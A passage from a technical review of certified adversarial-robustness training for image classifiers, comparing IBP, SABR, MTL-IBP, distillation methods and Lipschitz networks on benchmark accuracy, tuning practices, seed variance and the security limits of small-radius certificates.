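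Switching neurons off can also hurt clean accuracy. When the second hidden neuron of the small network is off, only one path per pair remains, so the tightness at ε = 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 1, but the two classes then tie.

### IBP training and the size of the box

The third theorem concerns the worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss, which is the part of the IBP loss that comes from the perturbation. Under certain assumptions, a small gradient step on this difference cannot lower the tightness of a linear network. The worst-case loss falls when IBP's intervals shrink, and if the exact intervals hardly change in width, the tightness, which is the ratio of exact width to IBP width, rises.

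The assumptions are strong. Tightness must be the same for every input-output pair, and the exact widths must change much less than the IBP widths when the weights change. In the revised proof, the relative gradient of an exact width may be at most c times that of the IBP width, where 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c and M is the largest sum of absolute coefficients for any output. With 784 pixels and coefficients of average absolute value 0.1, M is 78.4 and c can be at most about 0.006. The theorem thus covers cases where the exact widths are almost fixed. It gives only the direction of the change in tightness, so the size of the increase in practice has to be measured.

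The paper measured it for several training methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 architecture. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training method | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Clean / certified accuracy, % | Tightness, ε = 8/255 | Clean / certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
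| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls with every increase in tightness. The tightest network has the lowest certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, but the two tightest have the highest at ε = 8/255. These methods differ in more than tightness, so the table cannot show that tightness causes the loss of clean accuracy.

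SABR makes the effect of box size easier to isolate because a single setting controls how large a box it propagates. On a seven-layer network at ε = 2/255, shrinking the box raised both clean and certified accuracy until its radius was 40% of the full radius, where tightness fell below 0.5. IBP training at ε = 2/255 makes the network tighter than a good verifier needs. STAPS, which runs IBP through the first layers and attacks the remaining ones, showed a similar but weaker trend as the attack covered more layers.

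In a further experiment, the paper varied the perturbation radius ε and the size of SABR's propagated box separately. Tightness increased with the size of the box, reaching 0.98 for large boxes, and depended little on ε. PGD training barely changed tightness at any radius. For ε up to 0.005, the networks trained with IBP or SABR had lower certified accuracy than the PGD-trained ones because they misclassified so many more clean images. From ε = 0.01 upwards, they had higher certified accuracy.

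The theory also suggests that wide networks suit IBP better than deep ones. Depth lowers the initial tightness exponentially and width only polynomially, so training has less slack to remove from a wide network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the share of training images that IBP certified rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell and then rose, which the paper takes as a sign that the deeper networks were more heavily regularised. Widening the network gave steady but diminishing gains.

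On a fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.1, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803. The gains on convolutional networks were much smaller. Doubling the width of an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%, although the paper says that wider networks did better in all settings.

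### Why tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Training on better bounds often hurts, although it should help if loose bounds force the network to become so tight. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same convolutional MNIST network on five kinds of bounds and certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the bounds used in training. They measured the "tightness" of each kind of bound on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε, so it is not a ratio and can exceed 1.

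| Bounds used in training | Tightness (area) | Certified accuracy | Loss continuous in the weights? | Highly sensitive to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | No |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | No |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | Yes |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | Yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | Yes |

DeepZ is a form of zonotope propagation. hBox keeps exact linear relations through linear layers and stable ReLUs, and uses IBP's interval at unstable ones. IBP gave the best result in five of the six data set and network combinations tested.

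hBox makes the puzzle especially clear, because it is never looser than IBP on any network. Whatever weights IBP training finds, hBox certifies at least as many images with them. The best certified accuracy attainable with hBox is therefore at least as high as the best attainable with IBP, as Jovanović and colleagues prove for any such pair. They conclude that gradient descent finds worse weights with the tighter bounds. The proof compares the best possible certified accuracies, though, while training minimises a cross-entropy loss on a training set, so a poor match between the two could also contribute.

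Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the loss that could mislead gradient descent. One is discontinuity. For example, the output ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w, has a true minimum of 1 for every w up to 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU's output h from below with a line in its input z = x + w. When w ≤ 0, it uses the line h = 0, which gives the correct bound of 1. As soon as w exceeds zero, it switches to h = z, and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero, then rises again. Its slope is 0 before the drop and 1 after it, so the gradient on either side does not reflect the drop.

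hBox has a similar jump where a neuron becomes stable. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), their difference is always zero. While they are unstable, hBox treats them as independent and gives a lower bound of −(1 + w), which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both become always on, the terms cancel, and the bound leaps to 0. IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps.

The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first-layer weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) at unstable neurons, where u and l depend on the weights, and later layers multiply and add these ratios. For three linear layers of 100 neurons each, the final bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. A function of high degree can still be nearly straight, but in measurements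 during training, DeepZ was highly sensitive from an early stage, which is consistent with its poor results despite its continuity.

Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations support the idea that these properties trade off against each other. Jovanović and colleagues generated many variants, but removing one defect often introduced another or loosened the bounds, and none of the variants beat IBP. The researchers also deliberately widened IBP's intervals before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by a smaller amount that jumps as the bounds change. For one amount of widening, the constant version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The version with few jumps certified 81.8% because its bounds were tighter, but the version with the most jumps certified only 57.0%. A few discontinuities are apparently tolerable if the bounds get tighter, but many can ruin training.

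Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, emphasize the smoothness of the loss. They followed training on CIFAR-10 as ε rose to 8/255. At the start, the loss was 1.64 with IBP, 1.20 with CROWN-IBP's linear bounds and 0.85 with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. By the end, IBP had the lowest best test error, at 73.19%, compared with 75.82% for CROWN-IBP and 73.91% for Wong and Kolter's method. With the two linear methods, the loss varied far more along the gradient direction than with IBP, and successive gradients often pointed in different directions.

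Lee and colleagues start their explanation from the linear function g·x + b that bounds a score. Its maximum over the box contains the term ε‖g‖₁, and g changes with the weights. They derive an upper limit on how much the loss gradient can change in one step, and two of the limit's three terms measure how quickly g changes. IBP uses flat lines, so g is zero and both terms vanish. Jovanović and colleagues object that the derivation assumes more smoothness than hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP have. The experiments still provide some independent support. Lee and colleagues designed a variant of CROWN-IBP with more flat lower lines. It started from the same loss of 1.20 but trained more smoothly and reached the lowest error of the four, 70.92%.

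### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local minima are to blame, smoothing them away should let tight relaxations succeed. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ with its average over normally distributed changes to the weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + noise), where each noise entry has standard deviation σ.

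The averaged loss is provably infinitely differentiable, provided that L does not grow too fast, and averaging provably makes local minima less sharp. On a small network trained with PGD, averaging with σ = 0.000001 left a bad local minimum of the CROWN loss in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a real network, so it has to be estimated. The first method, PGPE, tries random changes to the weights in opposite pairs and moves along each change in proportion to the difference in loss between the two. It needs no gradients, but it takes many loss evaluations and explores only a few directions at a time. The table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer network, using the same complete verifier throughout.

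| Data set | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in every row, but part of this reversal comes from IBP losing three to four points. At the two larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients is still the best method in the table, and at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, smoothing does not help CROWN. Balauca and colleagues point to PGPE's computing demands, which forced short training runs and crude gradient estimates. They also suggest that large radii may require IBP's stronger regularisation.

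The second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed copies of the weights, which only doubles the computation. It improved CROWN training on a five-layer network. Certified accuracy rose from 53.16% to 54.91% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and from 95.95% to 97.15% on MNIST at ε = 0.1. At these small radii, CROWN with RGS also beat the leading IBP-based methods on the same architecture. The IBP-based methods still do better overall because they can train larger networks, for which CROWN takes too much computation.

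Why RGS works is less clear, because averaging gradients does not capture a jump. In the example with ReLU(x + w) + 1, the slopes on the two sides of w = 0 average to 0.5, which suggests that raising w raises the bound. But smoothing the bound itself, with σ = 0.1, gives a slope of about −3.5 there, because raising w makes the drop more likely. RGS's gains therefore suggest that local roughness matters, but they provide little evidence about discontinuities.

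In the same experiments, CROWN outperformed IBP even with ordinary gradients on the five-layer network at ε = 2/255, certifying 53.16% of the images compared with 45.36%. Lee and colleagues likewise note that Wong and Kolter's relaxation tends to perform better at that radius. Tighter bounds give worse results mainly at large radii, where more neurons are unstable and the relaxations have more jumps and changes in slope. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether there are further causes.

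### Losses that use less of the IBP bound

The most successful recent methods keep IBP's well-behaved loss but apply less of its pressure. SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), propagates a smaller box that contains an adversarial example and lies inside the box of allowed inputs. If s is its radius as a fraction of ε, the loss is

L_SABR = ℓ(ẑ(x′, sε), y),

where x′ is the centre of the smaller box and ẑ(x′, sε) holds the worst-case scores that IBP allows inside it. Setting s = 1 recovers IBP training on the full box. At s = 0 the box shrinks to the adversarial example, which gives adversarial training.

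In the small network at ε = 0.5, the input (0.5, 0.7) is adversarial because the two scores tie there. With s = 0.2, the smaller box has radius 0.1 and centre (0.6, 0.6). Separate output intervals give this box a certified margin of 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, compared with 0.2 − 2.2 = −2 for the full box. The loss falls from 2.13 to 0.91, much closer to the true worst loss of 0.69. However, the bound no longer applies to most of the allowed inputs.

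CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), keep the full box but give its bound less weight. CC-IBP mixes margins before computing the loss. For each rival class j, it combines the lead at the adversarial example with the certified margin from IBP:

mⱼ = (1 − α) · (lead over j at x_adv) + α · (IBP margin over j),

L_CC = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

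MTL-IBP computes the two losses first and then mixes them:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · ℓ(f(x_adv), y) + α · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y).

Both losses reduce to adversarial training at α = 0 and to IBP training, without a separate clean loss, at α = 1. MTL-IBP is the loss of Gowal and colleagues with κ = 1 − α and an adversarial image in place of the clean one.

At ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, CC-IBP gives the small network a margin of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 and a loss of 0.91, the same as SABR with s = 0.2. The match is specific to this example, where the margin shrinks in proportion to the box. MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 2.13 = 0.98. For the same α, CC-IBP's loss never exceeds MTL-IBP's, because cross-entropy is convex, so the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses.

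### Whether a width penalty could do the same

A width penalty added to an adversarial loss also encourages narrow intervals, and its coefficient sets how strongly. To the extent that the penalty removes slack, it should push the network's weights towards the same sign conditions as IBP training does, with the same risk to clean accuracy.

But shrinking the scores also lowers the penalty, without raising the tightness. This helps less with MTL-IBP, because both of its losses decrease as the margin grows on images that the network classifies correctly throughout the box.

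The IBP term in MTL-IBP also weakens once an image has a large certified margin, as the worst-case loss does, while a width penalty still pushes the bounds closer together. No value of the penalty weight λ recovers IBP training. As α approaches 1, MTL-IBP still rewards certified correct answers, whereas a very heavy width penalty favours constant scores.

ForwAbs, the output-width penalty of De Palma, Durand and colleagues, has this form. IBP could certify almost no images on the networks trained with it, although they tuned it for resistance to attacks. IBP-R, which penalizes triangle area instead of width, comes closer to the purpose. In the comparison on the four-layer network, it certified more images than SABR at ε = 2/255 with a tightness of only 0.033, but fewer at ε = 8/255. A penalty on bounds can therefore compete at a small radius, where a strong verifier can handle loose intervals,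 but this one did not make the intervals tight enough at the larger radius.

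## Clean and certified accuracy measured against interval-based training

Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. Koller and colleagues' SABR baseline reached 40.0% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, while *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports 63.61% for SABR at the same radius. The two results differ by 24 points because of the network, the tuning and the verifier. That is about ten times the gap between SABR and set-based training in Koller and colleagues' comparison. A penalty on certified bounds should therefore be compared with a baseline that uses the same network, the same radius and a verifier of similar strength.

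Recent papers use nearly the same setup. They train CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation introduced by Shi and colleagues, and certify it using a complete verifier with a time limit of 600 or 1,000 seconds per image. Two methods from 2026 that use this setup reportedly achieve the best results so far.

### Learning from a teacher

Both methods use distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is a CNN7 trained only against attacks. The student should keep some of the teacher's accuracy while IBP bounds make it verifiable.

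CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, combines the CC-IBP loss with a teacher penalty on the last hidden layer, the squared distance from the teacher's output t to the farther end of the student's interval. It first mixes each interval in the way that CC-IBP mixes margins. If h is the neuron's output on the adversarial example and [l, u] is its IBP interval, the mixed interval is

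[(1 − α)h + αl, (1 − α)h + αu].

In the small network at ε = 0.5, the second hidden neuron outputs 0 on the adversarial input (0.5, 0.7), and its IBP interval after the ReLU is [0, 1.8]. If t = 0.8 and α = 1, the end of the interval farther from t is 1.8 and the penalty is 1.0. With α = 0.2, the mixed interval is [0, 0.36], the farther end is 0 and the penalty is 0.64. The penalty is also 0.64 with α = 0, which removes the bounds. For small α, the penalty depends mostly on how far the neuron's output on the adversarial input is from t, and hardly on the width of the interval.

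Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, apply the teacher to the outputs instead. Their method, AD-CERT, has the loss

L = (1 − α) · KL(p_teacher(x) ‖ p(x_adv)) + α · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y).

Here p_teacher(x) is the vector of the teacher's class probabilities on the original image, and p(x_adv) is the vector of the student's on the adversarial example. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two vectors are equal. The second term is the ordinary IBP loss, so AD-CERT is MTL-IBP with the teacher's probabilities replacing the label in the adversarial term.

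This change gives the adversarial term a finite optimum, whereas cross-entropy with a fixed label keeps falling as the labeled class's logit lead grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is smallest when the student's logit for the first class exceeds its logit for the second by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

Each cell in the table shows clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. All the networks are CNN7. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations for each method and setting, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy. IBP-R, by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, penalises the triangle areas of unstable neurons.

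| Source and verifier | Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues; complete verifier, 1,000 s | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| same | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| same | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| Kaulen and colleagues; α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
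| same | SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| same | MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*; OVAL, 600 s | SABR | 79.38 / 63.54 | 52.34 / 35.16 | 41.13 / 26.46 |
| same | MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 63.21 | 54.22 / 35.06 | 41.20 / 26.37 |
| same | IBP-R | 79.55 / 60.84 | – | 41.10 / 25.95 |
| same | CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
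| Melis and colleagues; α,β-CROWN, 1,000 s | CC-Dist, retrained | 81.04 / 59.80 | 54.32 / 34.55 | 43.79 / 23.57 |
| same | AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

The table has no row for a direct penalty on bound width because no matched comparison appears to exist. Morawiecki and colleagues trained smaller networks and may have measured ε on a different scale. Koller and colleagues certified a six-layer network with a single zonotope pass. De Palma, Durand and colleagues tuned ForwAbs to resist attacks and certified the networks trained with it only with IBP. Tsay's networks don't sort inputs into classes, so they have no clean or certified accuracy to compare.

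IBP-R gives the closest comparison, since it penalises hidden bounds and was tested against the other methods with the same network, codebase and verifier. At ε = 2/255, its clean accuracy matches that of SABR and MTL-IBP, but its certified accuracy is 2.4 to 2.7 points lower, and the 95% confidence intervals over four runs do not overlap. On TinyImageNet, the differences between the three methods are within their confidence intervals. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* omits IBP-R at ε = 8/255 because its earlier results at that radius were much worse.

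CC-Dist also penalizes hidden bounds, and it improves on CC-IBP, which has no teacher. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.8 points and certified accuracy by 0.9. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and certified accuracy by 1.2. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.1 points and any change in certified accuracy was within the error. Narrower intervals probably explain little of the gain at ε = 2/255, because the version with α = 0, whose penalty uses no bounds, did about as well.

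How AD-CERT compares with CC-Dist depends on whether one uses the published CC-Dist results or those of Melis and colleagues, who retrained CC-Dist in their own setup with AD-CERT's teacher and settings. Retraining hardly changed CC-Dist's clean accuracy or its resistance to AutoAttack, but lowered its certified accuracy by more than 4 points at ε = 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. Against the retrained networks, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 5.4 and 4.1 points higher in those two settings. Against the published results, it is only about 0.6 points higher, and AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 2.4 and 3.8 points lower. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning and another teacher could narrow the gap.

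### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Mao and colleagues built CTBench because earlier papers had used different training schedules and verifiers, and had often tuned their methods poorly. Under common settings, almost every method did better than its original paper had reported. The newer methods' advantage shrank considerably once the older ones were tuned as carefully.

CTBench still gives one result per method and setting. Every method has hyperparameters that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single pair of numbers may reflect how the tuner chose to balance the two as much as the method's quality. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare Pareto fronts. A configuration is on the front if no other tested configuration is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

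They searched for the fronts automatically, with three runs of 100 trials for each method and setting. The search covered the learning rate, the lengths of the warm-up and of the increase in ε, the training radius, the strength of Shi and colleagues' penalties, and each method's own settings. Certifying every trial with a complete verifier would have taken too long, so they ranked trials by what IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN could certify, and used α,β-CROWN only on configurations from the resulting front. Their code gave results close to the published ones when run with the published settings, so the code does not explain the improvements.

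The search improved older methods considerably. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from 67.60% in CTBench to 76.33%, and its certified accuracy rose from 57.11% to 60.94%. The gains came partly from using the weight κ to shift training gradually from the clean loss to the worst-case loss. Later work had dropped this gradual shift as unnecessary, but IBP and CROWN-IBP both did better with it in the search.

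At ε = 8/255, CTBench suggested that all methods reach about the same certified accuracy but differ in clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues also find similar certified accuracy, but a smaller difference in clean accuracy. In CTBench, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher than IBP's. After the search, the gap is 3.2 points between the configurations in the table, and 1.6 points if the IBP configuration is swapped for one with a quarter of a point less certified accuracy.

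They also report that at ε = 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when clean accuracy matters most, while SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy does. The eight configurations they tabulate for this radius don't show that pattern. An IBP network has the highest certified accuracy, 35.35%, and the lowest clean accuracy, 50.98%. The differences are so small that any ranking of the methods at this radius looks fragile.

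After the search, SABR and MTL-IBP still outperform IBP at ε = 2/255 by more than 10 points in clean accuracy and more than 8 points in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, the search raised SABR's clean accuracy by 10.0 points and its certified accuracy by 7.9 points over CTBench.

These gains also affect the case for distillation. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network beats AD-CERT on both clean and certified accuracy, and their MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's at almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, another of their SABR networks reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist, without a teacher. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the lower CTBench figures. The comparison across papers is still uneven, because Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per method, while Melis and colleagues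 did only a little tuning by hand.

### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned their main results on the test images, which they call a common but clearly problematic practice in this field. A configuration chosen this way partly fits quirks specific to those images, so its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on new ones.

Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, and using the test set only for the final check. The fronts tuned on the test set were strictly better for all four methods at ε = 2/255, and better almost everywhere at ε = 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. Some of the gap could instead come from training on fewer images, unless the final networks were trained on the full training set.

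The inflation need not change the ranking of methods if it affects them all equally. But it makes small improvements harder to trust, because a method given more trials has more chances to fit the test images.

### Random seeds

The random seed also affects training because it determines the initial weights and the order of the images. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the seed alone can change certified robustness.

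Le and Cao trained ten small four-layer residual networks on MNIST and ten more to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. The networks in each group differed only in their seeds. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images at each of several radii, for up to five minutes per image.

| Data set and radius | Mean certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
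|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST, ε = 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars, ε = 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars, ε = 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The ordinary test accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compared the spread in certified robustness with the largest improvement claimed in each of 11 papers, none of which reported confidence intervals. The improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points and included those of CROWN-IBP, COLT and SABR. All were smaller than the largest standard deviation on either data set. The difference was statistically significant for every improvement on MNIST and for all but the largest on the Mars images.

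Choosing the best seed does not reliably solve the problem. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the MNIST networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966, but on the Mars images the correlation was as low as 0.311.

The size of this spread does not apply to the benchmarks in the accuracy table, because Le and Cao trained with ordinary cross-entropy, without attacks or bounds, and tested at radii where certified robustness drops sharply. On MNIST, the mean falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to ε. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a spread of roughly 0.001, or a seventh, in the radius a network can withstand. Certified training on MNIST gives certified accuracies above 93% at ε = 0.3, a radius more than 40 times as large.

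Repeated runs of certified training vary far less. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their configurations with three seeds, the largest standard deviation was 0.5 points. Melis and colleagues also used three seeds, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and found standard deviations in certified accuracy of 0.15 points for AD-CERT, 0.32 for CC-Dist and 0.90 for MTL-IBP. An improvement of 7 points is much larger than any of these deviations, so Le and Cao's result gives little reason to doubt the large gains from SABR and CROWN-IBP.

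Their demand for confidence intervals still applies, because the latest improvements are much smaller. Over the three seeds, AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and MTL-IBP 35.05%. The difference of 0.73 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to establish that AD-CERT is better at this radius. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration in their search only once, so a lucky run could enter the Pareto front. When they repeated the runs, some configurations were worse than others on both measures.

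### Small and large radii

Making a network verifiable lowers its clean accuracy much more at larger ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the first CC-Dist student has a clean accuracy of 81.55%, about 7 points below its teacher's 88.23%. At ε = 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is 55.13%, about 23 points below its teacher's 78.16%.

At the small radius, ε = 2/255, much of the certified accuracy can come from the verifier rather than from tight intervals. CROWN alone certifies 51.35% of the test images for the original MTL-IBP network, and branch and bound raises this to 63.24%. Training can therefore leave the intervals fairly loose and mainly improve resistance to attacks. AD-CERT's best setting at this radius gives the IBP loss a weight of only α = 0.01.

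At ε = 8/255, the same two steps give 34.64% and 35.44%, so splitting neurons adds less than one percentage point. The larger box has more unstable neurons, so verification will run out of time on a network that relies on many splits. Training has to tighten the bounds instead, and AD-CERT's best α rises to 0.5. The network is then subject to the drawbacks of tight IBP bounds, which are constraints on weight signs and pressure towards inactive neurons.

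Better verifiers would not recover much of this loss. CC-Dist's certified accuracy is 1.4 points below its accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, compared with 6.2 points at ε = 2/255. At the larger radius, the network misclassifies almost all the uncertified images, either unmodified or under attack. Mao and colleagues add that different certified networks make many of the same mistakes, which suggests that the images themselves are hard for this kind of training.

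### Where Lipschitz networks lead

Networks of a different design do better at ε = 8/255. SortNet builds its layers from distance functions so that no score can change by more than ε when every pixel changes by at most ε. A prediction is certified whenever the top score on the clean input exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε. Checking this takes one ordinary forward pass.

Melis and colleagues cite 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy for SortNet at this radius. The best ReLU network in the table reaches 35.84% certified accuracy, with slightly lower clean accuracy. At ε = 2/255, SortNet is far behind, with 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, and on TinyImageNet it reaches only 25.69% and 18.18%.

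A plausible reason is that SortNet limits how fast its scores can change at every input, regardless of the radius. At a small radius, a ReLU network can remain more flexible because branch and bound can verify it after training. At a large radius, the ReLU network loses about as much clean accuracy as SortNet, and verification must still propagate bounds through each of its layers, while SortNet's guarantee follows from its construction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at large radii.

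SortNet's lead weakens the case for width penalties on ReLU networks at ε = 8/255. A penalty encourages small changes in the scores inside the box, while SortNet's architecture limits how much they can change.

### Which advantages of width penalties hold up

The claim that width penalties stabilise training has the best support. Shi and colleagues' growth penalty, which limits how quickly bound widths grow from layer to layer, is now a usual part of certified training. Melis and colleagues apply it only during the warm-up, with a weight of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues found that a smaller weight than in earlier work gave strictly better trade-offs for CROWN-IBP on TinyImageNet.

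Faster convergence matters less than it did in 2019 because Shi and colleagues' changes to IBP training have since shortened the schedule. Another reason is that longer schedules helped on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where SABR improved when ε grew more slowly and MTL-IBP improved with more epochs of ordinary training at the start.

A more efficient way to compute widths would not save much computation in current methods either. Melis and colleagues estimate that a training step with MTL-IBP takes M + 2 times as much computation as an ordinary one, where M is the number of attack steps and the 2 is for the IBP bounds. With eight attack steps, the bounds account for a fifth of the total. Halving the computation for the bounds, as ForwAbs does, would save a tenth of the total.

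Verification time has more room for improvement. AD-CERT took about 7 hours to train on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and the networks then took about 73 hours to certify. At ε = 8/255, training took about 4 hours and certification about 10. Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty and Tsay's width penalty both made exact solvers much faster, though on smaller networks. It would be worth testing whether they also speed up a current verifier on CNN7, and how much they reduce accuracy there.

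Kaulen and colleagues urge the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images. For their MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged.

Of the claims made for width penalties, better accuracy has the weakest support. Morawiecki and colleagues' penalty lowers verified error, on average, by about as much as a change of random seed can. IBP-R matches the IBP-based losses on TinyImageNet but does worse on CIFAR-10. No published result shows a direct width penalty beating a well-tuned SABR or MTL-IBP network under matched conditions.

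### Certificates and security

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would certify robustness only to very small changes. The TinyImageNet radius of 1/255 is a single brightness level in an ordinary digital image, and 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. An attacker can move the input outside the box by rotating the picture, changing the lighting or sticking a printed patch on the object. Inside the box, the best ReLU network in the table leaves 64% of the CIFAR-10 test images uncertified at ε = 8/255.

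Certified networks can also be easier to attack than uncertified ones. At ε = 8/255, CC-Dist's uncertified teacher classified 41.62% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 36.80% for the certified student. On this view, a defender who chooses the student gives up clean accuracy and measured robustness for a proof that covers only changes up to a fixed size, which a real attacker can exceed.

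A stronger attack might substantially lower the teacher's 41.62% accuracy under attack, since the verifier certified none of the first 500 test images for the teacher. The student's accuracy under attack is within two points of its certified accuracy, so a stronger attack inside the box can't lower it by much.

Inputs also change without an attacker. Le and Cao cite sensor noise and uncleaned data as reasons to want local robustness in safety-critical systems. A certificate covers all such noise that stays within ε. Mao and colleagues also see potential for certified training to help with inputs unlike the training data, which may lie well outside the box, but this is not guaranteed.

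The reply succeeds for small disturbances and for attackers who are confined to the box, but it does not make a small-ε certificate a general security guarantee. To use such a certificate in a security argument, a system's designers would have to show that an attacker cannot change the input by more than ε, which is rarely possible when the attacker controls what is in front of the camera.
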